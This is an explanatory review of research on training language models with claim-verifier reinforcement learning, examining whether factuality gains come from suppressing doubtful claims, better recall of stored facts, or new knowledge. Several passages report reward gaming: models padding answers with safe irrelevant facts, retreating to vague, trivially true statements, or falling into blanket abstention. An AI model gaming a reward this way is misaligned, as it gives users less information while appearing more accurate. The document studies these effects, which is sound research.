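# Whether claim-verifier reinforcement learning adds knowledge or only reshapes what models already know

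## How the training works and three ways it could reduce errors

Claim-verifier reinforcement learning is a method for training language models to state fewer falsehoods. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it can state about the world without looking anything up depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most factual content enters the weights during pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model is fluent on almost any subject but unreliable on many, because it states invented claims, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same confident tone as true ones.

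A claim verifier is an automatic system that extracts the individual factual claims from an answer and judges each against retrieved evidence. In claim-verifier reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers, the verifier's judgments determine the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. Models trained this way make fewer false claims, but it is much less clear why. The model may leave out doubtful claims, it may state more of the facts already in its weights, or the training may have put new facts there. Leaving claims out gives the reader less information, and drawing on stored facts is limited to what the weights already contain. A method that added facts could keep improving a model for as long as someone supplied questions.

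### One training step

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe the whole procedure in unusual detail in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They start with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, briefly fine-tune it in the ordinary way on the best of its own answers, and then run reinforcement learning on about 4,000 synthetic questions. They give the example prompt "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?"

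The current model answers the prompt four times. It samples each token randomly, so the answers differ. One might put the hospital's founding in 1736, another in 1738, and a third might give no year. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer, but the verifier checks only the answer.

A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then lists the checkable claims in each answer ("Bellevue is in Manhattan", "Bellevue opened in 1736"). The system runs a Google search for each claim, and the 70B model compares the claim with the results. A claim is supported if the results back it up and unsupported otherwise. F is the number of supported claims in an answer, U is the number of unsupported claims, and T = F + U is the total. An unsupported claim can be true, since an obscure detail counts against the answer if the search finds nothing about it.

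The verdicts are then combined into one score per answer. The score is based mainly on factual precision, F/T, and Chen and colleagues add a term for relevance to the question. Much of the engineering went into computing the score quickly. VeriScore, the public claim verifier they adapted, took about two minutes per answer. They cut that to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, using 32 high-end GPUs for the verifier alone.

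Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, turns the four rewards into an update. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of the group as the yardstick. In a group of N answers, the advantage of answer i is

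$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

With rewards of 0.50, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.55, the average is 0.60 and the advantages are −0.10, 0, +0.15 and −0.05. The update makes the tokens of the third answer more probable and those of the first and fourth less so, while a penalty discourages drift away from the starting model. (The original algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation. Chen and colleagues follow a later variant that leaves this out.)

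Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the third answer contains three false claims, the update makes those more likely too, and it makes the true claims in the first answer less likely. The kinds of claim that tend to appear in better answers become more likely overall only after thousands of prompts.

During training, the retrieved evidence goes to the verifier and never reaches the model. The verifier returns a single number for each answer. If none of the four answers gives 1736, the rewards cannot steer the model towards that year. At most, the update can favour an answer that gives no year.

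After training, the model answers test questions from its weights alone, without the verifier or the search engine. Chen and colleagues leave search by the trained model for future work. Any improvement must therefore be in the weights, as a change either in what the model tends to put in an answer or in the factual content it stores.

### From a score to a training signal

Claim-level checking began as a way of testing models. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) broke biographies into atomic facts, short sentences that carry one piece of information each, and measured the share that Wikipedia supports. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the paper also introduced an automatic estimator that came within 2% of the human scores. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) then used such scores to make training data. It sampled several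 answers to each prompt, marked the better-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained on this fixed collection with direct preference optimization (DPO). This is offline training, because all the answers come from the model as it was before the training began.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, added factuality pairs to general instruction training. In their pilot study on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on pairs of the model's own answers gave a FActScore of 41.6. The score was only 23.5 when the preferred answers came from a copy of the model with access to retrieved documents, even though those answers contained better facts than the model could produce alone. Lin and colleagues suspect that these answers contained information unknown to the model, and that imitating them encouraged it to write about unfamiliar matters.

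Online training scores answers generated by the current version of the model. Chen and colleagues, whose first version appeared in 2025, present their method as the first online recipe for long-form factuality, but *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) had already run PPO online with the model judging its own output. Other variants followed within months. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained small dedicated models to extract and check claims during training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) simplified the reward to a yes or no for the whole answer, based on whether it contains errors. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used both this reward and Chen and colleagues' reward as baselines. The size of the gains is still in some doubt. Chen and colleagues report a rise in average precision from 45.0%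 to 68.1%, but a rerun on a smaller budget in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) recovered roughly a tenth of the published gains on two of their test sets.

### Stored, accessible, stated

Whether a model "knows" a fact has at least three answers, and the three candidate explanations come apart only once these are separate.

The lowest level is the stored fact, which the weights encode whether or not the model states it when asked. Researchers can't read facts directly off the weights, so they use proxies. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses two tasks. One gives the model a Wikipedia passage that breaks off just before the fact, and the other follows that passage with a direct question. A fact counts as encoded if the model gets it right in more than half of its gradable attempts on at least one task. Counting as known is harder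 and requires the model to be right more than half the time on each of four questions, which cover two phrasings and both directions (which band played its first gig at this club, and at which club did this band play its first gig). On the paper's 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025, encoded 95–98% but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first.

Accessibility is how often the correct answer appears when the model is sampled many times on the same question. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) measures it with 128 samples. Like most research on this level, the paper uses short questions with known answers and no claim verifier.

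The model's default answer is the single answer that a user sees. Experimenters usually get it by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step.

In the founding-year example, a model might answer 1738 by default but give the correct year, 1736, in 12 of 128 samples. The correct year is then accessible, even though it isn't the model's default answer. Another model might never produce 1736 in 128 samples but still complete the sentence correctly when given the opening of the encyclopedia article. For that model, the year is stored but, for practical purposes, inaccessible.

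Facts of the second kind do seem to exist. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 short questions from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and trained a simple classifier to score candidate answers from the model's internal activations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This result calls for some caution, because ranking a supplied answer first is easier than producing it. Still, a model's failure to produce an answer is weak evidence that it lacks the fact, and producing the answer at least once is imperfect evidence that it has the fact, since a model guessing among a dozen plausible years will sometimes hit the right one.

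### Three routes to the same score

Suppression raises precision by leaving out claims that are likely to be false. It changes only what the model states, without altering the model's stored knowledge or making any correct answer easier to sample. GRPO can readily produce suppression because an answer that omits the founder's name will usually score higher than an otherwise equal answer that gets the name wrong.

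Improved access makes facts the model already stores more likely to appear in its default answer, without adding new ones. The correct year goes from appearing in 12 of 128 samples to appearing in most of them. Training can directly reward recall of a fact only if at least one sampled answer contains it, but it might also improve recall more generally, including for facts that never appeared in the samples.

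Acquisition stores a new fact or falsehood in the model's weights. Because the evidence never reaches the model, it can acquire a fact only by guessing. If it generates a true claim by chance and the verifier marks it as supported, the update makes that claim more probable. A false claim that the verifier wrongly accepted would be stored in the same way.

A rise in precision may not show which of these took place, as an invented example illustrates. A model writes a biography with 10 true and 10 false claims, and the verifier makes no mistakes, so precision is 0.50. Under suppression, the trained model drops seven of the false claims and also one true claim, because it can't tell perfectly which claims are doubtful. Under improved access, it replaces five false claims with correct ones that were already in its weights before training. Under acquisition, it also replaces five false claims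 with correct ones, but these entered the weights during training. Precision rises to 0.75 in all three cases.

| | F | U | T | Precision | Were the five corrected facts stored before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | – |
| Suppression | 9 | 3 | 12 | 0.75 | no facts corrected |
| Improved access | 15 | 5 | 20 | 0.75 | yes |
| Acquisition | 15 | 5 | 20 | 0.75 | no |

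Precision is 0.75 for all three biographies. Readers learn less than before from the second biography and 50% more from each of the other two.

Real answers mix these routes. In the Bellevue illustration, the untrained model names a founder, dates the founding to 26 April 1738 and puts emergency visits at over 170,000 a year. The trained model's answer omits the founder and the visit count, which looks like suppression. It also adds the street address, which Chen and colleagues describe as existing knowledge that the untrained model had left out. The year is harder to classify. They list it among the suppressed details, but the trained model's answer gives 1736, which is correct. This could be improved access or something learned in training. Telling which would require knowing how often the untrained model gives 1736 over many samples, not just one pair of answers. The lay summary of *Learning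 to Reason for Factuality* mentions only suppression, in which the model learns to refrain from making unsupported claims.

### Measurements that separate the routes

When Min and colleagues introduced their score, they acknowledged that it measures precision but not recall, so a model that abstains often or states fewer facts may score higher. In all three systems they tested, claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones, which suggests that a model could also raise its precision just by stopping sooner.

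The simplest remedy is to report F and U separately. Suppression lowers U and leaves F flat or falling, while the other two routes raise F. Tian and colleagues reported both, and their offline experiments provide a real example of the pattern in the invented table. The starting model, a fine-tuned Llama-1 7B, averaged 13.8 correct and 12.2 incorrect facts per biography. Training on pairs scored against Wikipedia gave 14.8 correct and 3.8 incorrect, while training on pairs scored by the model's own confidence gave 10.6 and 2.9. The two precisions are similar, at 81% and 78%, but the confidence-trained model lost about a quarter of its correct facts and the Wikipedia-trained model lost none.

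A rising F can also be misleading. In an early run, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The verifier counted those facts even though the model had not become any better at recalling facts about Wildes.

Measuring recall against a fixed list closes that gap. Someone decides in advance which facts a good answer should contain, and the score is the share of those facts that appear. Padding doesn't raise the score, and omitting a listed fact out of caution lowers it. Such lists are hard to write for open-ended questions. VeriScore instead divides F by the median number of claims per answer in the dataset, but Chen and colleagues dropped this measure, partly because the ratio can exceed 1. The 2,150 facts from Calderon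 and colleagues are a proper fixed list, but they come with short questions.

Neither F nor recall separates the last two rows of the table. For that, researchers turn to pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and compare it before and after training. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate it. Draw n samples for a question, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that k draws without replacement include at least one of them:

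$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The score is the average over all questions. A fact that appears in 4 of 128 samples has a pass@1 of about 3% and a pass@32 of about 69%, so a single default answer would almost always miss it, but someone who sampled 32 answers would probably find it.

Better access to existing knowledge should raise pass@k at small k and leave it nearly unchanged at large k, because the untrained model could already produce the correct answers given enough attempts. Acquiring new knowledge should raise it at large k as well. A model that has only learned to decline would not improve at any k. This comparison comes from research on reasoning, where DeepSeekMath found that reinforcement learning improved the majority vote over many samples but left pass@k unchanged. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found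 that untrained models scored higher at large k on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. These results concern problem solving and may not carry over to remembering facts.

An improvement at large k also does not prove that the model learned new facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model can hold a fact that does not appear in 1,000 sampled answers. Training could make such a fact likely enough to be sampled without adding any knowledge, and the curve would rise just as it does for a new fact. Yang and colleagues guard against one way of confusing the two by removing every test question about a fact that also occurs in the training questions, so that the model cannot have learned the tested facts by guessing them in training.

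A more direct way to test whether training adds knowledge is to train the model on facts that were absent from pretraining, then check whether it states them afterwards. Events after the end of the pretraining data are the natural choice for a claim verifier. Laboratory studies of memory usually use invented people and places, but the search engine would find nothing about them.

These sharper tests are awkward to run on claim-verifier training itself, because a question like "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" has no single right answer to look for in k samples. An experimenter would have to fix a list of facts about the hospital, sample many long answers and check each one for every fact. Short questions avoid this difficulty, which is why much of the cleanest evidence comes from them and has to stand in for evidence about long answers.

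## The view that models learn to leave out doubtful claims

The idea that reinforcement learning can teach a model when to withhold an answer is older than claim verifiers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, set it out in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. When a model is fine-tuned to imitate answers written by people, the writers can't see which facts it has stored. An answer that includes a fact the model lacks teaches it to produce specific details it has no basis for, while an "I don't know" about a fact it has stored teaches it to withhold something it could have stated. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it scores the model's own answers. If confident right answers earn the most, confident wrong ones the least, and hedges and refusals something in between, the model can learn by trial and error to base its refusals on whatever internal signs of uncertainty it has.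 The classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained on internal activations suggests that models do have such signs.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models bluff because most evaluations reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score, so models tuned to do well on such tests learn to guess. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change the scoring of its established benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination. On this account, a change of scoring should make a model more truthful without adding new facts to its weights. Claim-verifier reinforcement learning makes that change in the training reward.

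### When a claim is worth including

A little algebra shows how strong the incentive is. Take the reward F/(T + 1), which is factual precision with one added to the denominator, so that a single safe claim scores only 1/2. An answer already has F supported claims out of T, and the model could add one more, which the verifier would support with probability p. The expected reward then changes by

$$\frac{F+p}{T+2}-\frac{F}{T+1}=\frac{1}{T+2}\left(p-\frac{F}{T+1}\right)$$

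The extra claim raises the expected reward only if p exceeds F/(T + 1), the reward the answer would get without it. This threshold rises as the model improves. For a biography with 10 supported claims out of 20, the threshold is 0.48, so a claim with a 60% chance of support is worth including. Once training raises the supported claims to 15 out of 20, the threshold is 0.71 and the same claim lowers the expected reward, although the model's confidence in it has not fallen.

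Suppose a model could make thirty claims about someone: four with a 95% chance of being true, six with 80%, ten with 50% and ten with 20%. If it states them all, it will get 15.6 right and 14.4 wrong on average, a precision of 52%. The best answer under this reward contains only the ten claims with at least an 80% chance of being true. On average, 8.6 of these will be right and 1.4 wrong, which raises precision by 34 points to 86% but leaves out seven true claims.

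The verifier can also fail to support true claims. If the search finds evidence for only 70% of the true statements about a minor figure, even a claim the model is certain of has p = 0.70 and falls below a threshold of 0.71. The reward therefore discourages true but obscure claims as well as doubtful ones.

Designers usually add something to counter this. *Only Say What You Know* writes the reward for one of its baselines as precision plus λ log(1 + F) plus a term for relevance, where λ sets the weight of the bonus for detail. An extra claim earns that bonus only if the verifier supports it. With T + 1 in the denominator as before, and the relevance term left out, the condition for including a claim becomes

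$$p>\frac{F/(T+1)}{1+\lambda\,(T+2)\,\log\frac{F+2}{F+1}}$$

At 15 supported claims out of 20, a λ of 0.1 lowers the bar from 0.71 to 0.63, and a λ of 0.5 lowers it to 0.43. The bar still rises with precision. With λ at 0.1, it is 0.40 for the biography with 10 supported claims out of 20, compared with 0.63 at 15 out of 20. The bonus also rewards safe facts that have little to do with the question, as with the immigration lawyer in Chen and colleagues' early run.

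An all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 for an answer without errors and 0 otherwise, is harsher. If claims are right or wrong independently, each added claim multiplies the chance of an error-free answer by the probability that the claim is right, so adding any uncertain claim lowers the expected reward. An empty answer is certain to earn the reward, an answer with ten claims that are each 95% likely to be right has a 60% chance, and one with twenty such claims has a 36% chance.

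The penalty for drifting away from the starting model is the main thing that keeps such a model from learning to say nothing. It is a standard result that, when this penalty has weight β, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales. With β = 0.001, the factor for a flawless answer, which has reward 1, is e^1000, so the ideal model is in effect the starting model with every flawed answer removed. This favours shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being correct, an answer with thirty claims is flawless 4% of the time, compared with 59% for an answer with five.

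On a short question, the same removal of wrong answers can improve recall. Suppose the starting model gives the right answer in 10% of samples, "I don't know" in 2% and wrong answers in the rest. Without the wrong answers, it would be right 83% of the time. So the all-or-nothing reward doesn't rule out better recall on the questions used in training. On new questions the model can only apply general habits, and only an experiment can show whether those habits lead it to recall answers or withhold them.

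### Rewarding only flawless answers

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* ran that experiment on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two open reasoning models. Its method, binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), isn't strictly a claim verifier because it doesn't split answers into claims. The training prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and the system fetched up to ten web pages for each one in advance. During training, a 32-billion-parameter model compared the whole answer with the most relevant passages and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. Neither a false detail that the pages don't mention nor an "I don't know" lowers the reward.

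The headline figure of 39.3% fewer hallucinations is a relative reduction for long answers from the 8B model, where the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. The paper's other two headline figures, 44.4% and 21.7%, are drops in percentage points. On PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, a relative reduction of 62%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, they fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, a relative reduction of 43%.

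On the short questions, all of the reduction in wrong answers came from abstention. The trained model said "I don't know" to 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. The untrained model seldom did, although the prompt invited it to. The published rates imply that the share of correct answers fell from about 20.4% to 18.0% on PopQA and from 48.8% to 44.2% on GPQA.

The model was fairly good at choosing what to withhold. About half of its original GPQA answers were wrong, but more than four fifths of the answers it replaced with abstentions were wrong. The difference is smaller on PopQA, where 95% of the replaced answers were wrong, because 78% of all the original answers were wrong and that left less room to do better than chance.

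The best evidence for suppression comes from a second test, in which the prompt asked the model for its best guess and didn't allow it to abstain. Accuracy went from 20.2% before training to 20.6% after it on PopQA, and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. If training had improved access to stored facts in general, or added many new ones, accuracy should have risen more. The test could have missed a gain confined to the topics of the training prompts.

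Long answers show a similar pattern. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of false claims therefore fell by about three quarters and the number of true ones by only 2%, whereas on PopQA the model lost about 12% of its correct answers while removing a smaller share of the wrong ones. Suppression alone may not fully explain the biography result. Choosing what to mention in a biography may be easier than deciding whether to answer a set question. The trained model could also have dropped some true claims and added others, leaving the total almost unchanged.

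The paper also reports that a model can learn to earn its reward with brief, uninformative answers if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is too weak. This happened in one ablation with the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001, and tripling the weight prevented it. A reward based on the share of supported claims did nearly as well on long answers, with 40.6% of claims false, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, where another model judges general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Its answers had shifted towards broad, trivially true statements. Replacing a specific claim with a vague one earns the reward just as well as leaving it out, and the reader loses about as much information.

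### Putting a price on "I don't know"

With short questions, a designer can directly set the threshold for answering. If the reward is c for a right answer, a for an abstention and w for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (a − w)/(c − w).

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The training questions have known answers, so a judge model compared each response with the reference, and there was no claim verifier. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without retrieved documents, averaged over four sets of questions, correct answers went from 32.1% to 31.0%, abstentions from 14.8% to 48.5%, and wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%. This is very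 effective suppression, since errors fell by about 33 points and correct answers by only about one.

Wei and colleagues' baselines happen to test Schulman's argument. Fine-tuning the same model on the reference answers made it worse, as he warned. It got 24.8% of questions right and 75.2% wrong, and never abstained. For another baseline, they drew 256 samples for each training question, relabelled the question "I don't know" if none was correct, and fine-tuned on the result. That model abstained on 46.6% of questions, about as often as the one trained with their reward, but it got only 19.9% right and 33.5% wrong. The model that had learned from rewards on its own answers was better at selecting which questions to abstain on.

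Stricter checking can also make a model abstain more. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with exact string matching, which rejects correct answers that are worded differently, the model abstained on 96% of their main test and answered none of it correctly, even with retrieved documents to draw on.

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, came closer to claim verification. They split the model's reasoning into single facts, checked these against a knowledge base and added the supported share to a reward of +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Leaving aside the reasoning term, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model's chance of being right is above two thirds. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a deliberately hard set of short factual questions. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to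 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, while correct answers stayed at 1.7%, or five questions. This is close to pure suppression, though the model had few correct answers to lose.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the +1, 0, −1 reward can also drive a model to abstain on every question, a failure it calls the abstention trap. GRPO trains a model only on differences in reward within a group of answers to the same question. Early in training, most of the groups that affect how often the model abstains contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining earns the highest reward in them. The model abstains more and more, and once every answer in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and learning stops. With batches of 64, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct soon reached 100% abstention.

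Gao and colleagues' remedy makes the reward for abstaining depend on the rest of the group. If any of the sampled answers is right, abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, it earns +1. In a group of eight with no other abstentions, answering then has the higher expected reward once the chance of being right reaches about 20%. They also train in two stages. The first uses a plain right-or-wrong reward for half of the questions, which encourages the model to keep attempting answers. The second uses the group-dependent reward for all of them.

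On NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, this method took the same Llama model from 38.7% correct, 6.0% abstained and 55.3% wrong to 42.7% correct, 40.6% abstained and 16.7% wrong. The paper's own run of the TruthRL reward gave 34.9% correct, 53.6% abstained and 11.5% wrong. The new method therefore avoided excessive abstention and produced more correct answers than the untrained model. But abstentions accounted for 34.6 of the 38.6 points by which wrong answers fell, and correct answers for only 4.0.

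In Gao and colleagues' ablation, the second stage reduced correct answers as well as errors, which doesn't quite support their claim that it turns errors into abstentions without sacrificing accuracy. Without that stage, the model answered 50.6% of questions correctly, abstained on 18.0% and got 31.4% wrong. Adding it cut wrong answers by about 15 points and correct answers by about 8. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset not used in training, the full method got 67.9% right, compared with 71.6% for the untrained model.

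### Filtering by confidence

If leaving out doubtful claims is what raises precision, a method that only filters them out should do about as well as reinforcement learning. Two papers from 2026 allow a rough comparison on long answers.

*Only Say What You Know* uses a claim verifier to score each step of a model's reasoning and label it reliable if enough of its claims have support. GPT-5 then edits the final answer to remove or soften anything that came from unreliable steps, under instructions to add nothing. In a check on 1,000 answers, this editing alone raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%, which gives some idea of how much suppression guided by a verifier's labels can improve factuality. Fine-tuning on the edited examples then teaches the model to label its own steps and filter its own answers without a verifier at test time.

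The paper compares this with its own runs of the two main reinforcement learning rewards. Recall here is the number of supported claims relative to a typical answer, capped at 100%. The figures are averages over five benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-8B precision | Qwen3-8B recall | Llama-3.1-8B precision | Llama-3.1-8B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.2 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 67.7 |
| Claim-verifier reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 63.0 | 80.6 |
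| Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 62.6 | 81.0 |
| Filtering | 70.8 | 73.1 | 70.4 | 79.0 |

On Qwen3-8B, filtering raised precision by over ten points and lowered recall by six, as one would expect from suppression. Reinforcement learning barely changed precision on either model, which makes it a suspiciously weak baseline. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Binary RAR raised the precision of Qwen3-8B on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%, but in this rerun precision stayed at about 30%. The training prompts and graders differ, but the baselines may well have had too little training, in which case the table overstates the advantage of filtering.

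Much of the rise in recall in all three Llama rows probably comes from an extra round of fine-tuning to make the models reason before answering. Reinforcement learning raised recall by 13 points without changing precision, which looks like the opposite of suppression. But filtering also raised recall by 11 points, even though it trains models on answers that have had material removed and none added.

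Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, have the model list its claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each, and keep only those at 0.8 or above. After some training on the format, a calibration stage uses DPO on pairs of outputs that contain the same claims and differ only in the confidence scores. A final stage of GRPO gives each claim a reward of z − 0.6, where z is 1 if the claim is supported and 0 if it isn't. Including a claim therefore raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 0.6 probability of being supported. This threshold doesn't depend on the rest of the answer or rise as the model improves.

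Training proceeds in stages, so the gains from each can be measured separately. On biographies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an accuracy of 49.2% before calibration, 64.7% after it and 65.9% after the final stage. The calibration stage adjusts only the stated confidence, so its 15.5-point gain presumably comes from better filtering. The factuality reward in the final stage added 1.2 points. On FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to provoke hallucinations, the two stages added 4.4 and 1.9 points. Liu and Wang report biography accuracy of 45.7% for the untrained model and 47.1% for Chen and colleagues' method. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the figure for Chen and colleagues comes from their own paper, and because the filtered model lists its own claims while a separate extractor identifies the claims in other answers. Liu and Wang also measured recall against a fixed list of facts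 and report that it stayed close to the untrained model's.

In both papers, filtering achieves at least as much precision as reinforcement learning without teaching the model any new facts. Learning to leave out doubtful claims could therefore explain most of reinforcement learning's gains in precision, though matching precision doesn't prove that it does.

### Where correct answers increased

Suppression alone can't account for an increase in the number of correct answers.

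Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found such an increase in a mixed training run, reported in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. For long answers, they used a claim verifier with an all-or-nothing reward, minus a penalty for giving little information. For short questions, they gave 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of being right is above 10%. The next table compares their result for Qwen3-4B with the other results on short questions, in percent before and after training. "Bar" is the chance of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than refusing.

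| Study and test | Bar | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, PopQA | 100% | 20.4 → 18.0 | 8.4 → 55.2 | 71.2 → 26.8 |
| Ren and colleagues, SimpleQA | 67% | 1.7 → 1.7 | 20.3 → 40.7 | 78.0 → 57.7 |
| Wei and colleagues, average of four tests | 50% | 32.1 → 31.0 | 14.8 → 48.5 | 53.1 → 20.5 |
| Gao and colleagues, full method, NaturalQuestions | varies | 38.7 → 42.7 | 6.0 → 40.6 | 55.3 → 16.7 |
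| Wang and colleagues, TriviaQA | 10% | 33.7 → 45.4 | 0.4 → 25.7 | 65.9 → 28.9 |
| Gao and colleagues, right-or-wrong reward, NaturalQuestions | 0% | 38.7 → 56.3 | 6.0 → 0.0 | 55.3 → 43.7 |

Correct answers increased only where the threshold was low. This pattern is only suggestive because the models and tests differ from row to row, but Gao and colleagues also found it with one model and one set of questions. They reported 56.3% correct with the threshold at zero and 34.9% at 50%.

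Some of these increases could be guesses on questions the model used to decline. Wei and colleagues also tried a plain right-or-wrong reward, which raised correct answers from 32.1% to 36.7% and eliminated abstentions. Since the untrained model abstained on 14.8% of questions, lucky guesses could account for the whole rise. They can't account for the whole rise in the last row of the table. The untrained model there abstained on only 6.0% of questions, so even if all of those had become correct answers, the total would be 44.7%. At least 11.6 points of the rise must come from questions the model previously got wrong.

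The gain also extended to biomedicine, which the training hadn't covered. On the BioASQ test, the right-or-wrong reward raised correct answers from 55.8% to 66.0%. The untrained model had abstained on just 0.3% of those questions, so fewer abstentions can explain little of the gain. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same training data gave 53.4%, so the gain probably didn't come from learning the expected form of answer.

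Some of the 11.7-point gain on TriviaQA may come from better phrasing, because Wang and colleagues trained on questions from the same collection and count an answer as correct only if it matches the reference directly. There was no comparable rise on SimpleQA, where Qwen3-4B went from 2.7% to 1.8% correct and their other model, MiMo-7B, from 1.9% to 2.2%. The training also mixed short questions with long ones, so the TriviaQA gain can't be attributed to the claim verifier.

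For long answers, the number of true claims per answer is the share of correct claims multiplied by the number of claims. On LongFact, which asks for detailed answers on many subjects, true claims per answer fell after training from 20.3 to 14.3 for Qwen3-4B and from 19.7 to 14.5 for MiMo-7B. On biographies, they fell from 3.8 to 3.1 for MiMo-7B but rose from 4.8 to 6.1 for Qwen3-4B, even though the trained Qwen3-4B declined to answer about 30% of the prompts. That rise is not robust, because it comes from 100 prompts and true claims fell to 2.7 in a variant whose reward ignored the reasoning. Chen and colleagues also report more supported claims per answer.

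The refusals that Wang and colleagues taught depended on an instruction in the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without that instruction at test time, the model stopped refusing, and its score on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

The course of training also suggests two separate processes. On TriviaQA, MiMo-7B's wrong answers fell steeply during the first 40 steps or so, while correct answers barely increased. Correct answers began to climb steadily only after the error rate had levelled off.

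## The view that stored facts become easier to reach

Gao and colleagues trained a model with a right-or-wrong reward, and it began to correctly answer questions it had previously got wrong, most likely because the training made stored facts easier to reach. The evidence for this view comes from experiments without claim verifiers. They reward the model when its answer to a short question matches a reference answer, so they provide only indirect evidence about long answers.

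### Facts that models store but rarely state

Training can improve access only if the weights hold facts that the model's default answers miss. *Inside-Out*, the study that drew 1,000 answers to each question, offers a way to measure how many there are. Take one question, some correct answers to it and some plausible wrong ones, and give every answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to that way of scoring, is

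$$K=\frac{\text{number of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{number of correct–wrong pairs}}$$

An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while an internal score can also use the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge hidden when an internal score gives a higher average K than any external one.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", almost zero. The two correct and four wrong candidates form eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities ordered three of these pairs correctly, so K is 0.375. The classifier trained on the model's activations ordered all eight correctly.

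Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the classifier than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The models' default answers were right on 21.2% of questions, and letting the classifier pick from the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates wherever the model had not produced it, the classifier's picks were right 32.0% of the time. For many questions, the obstacle was that the right answer was not among the model's samples.

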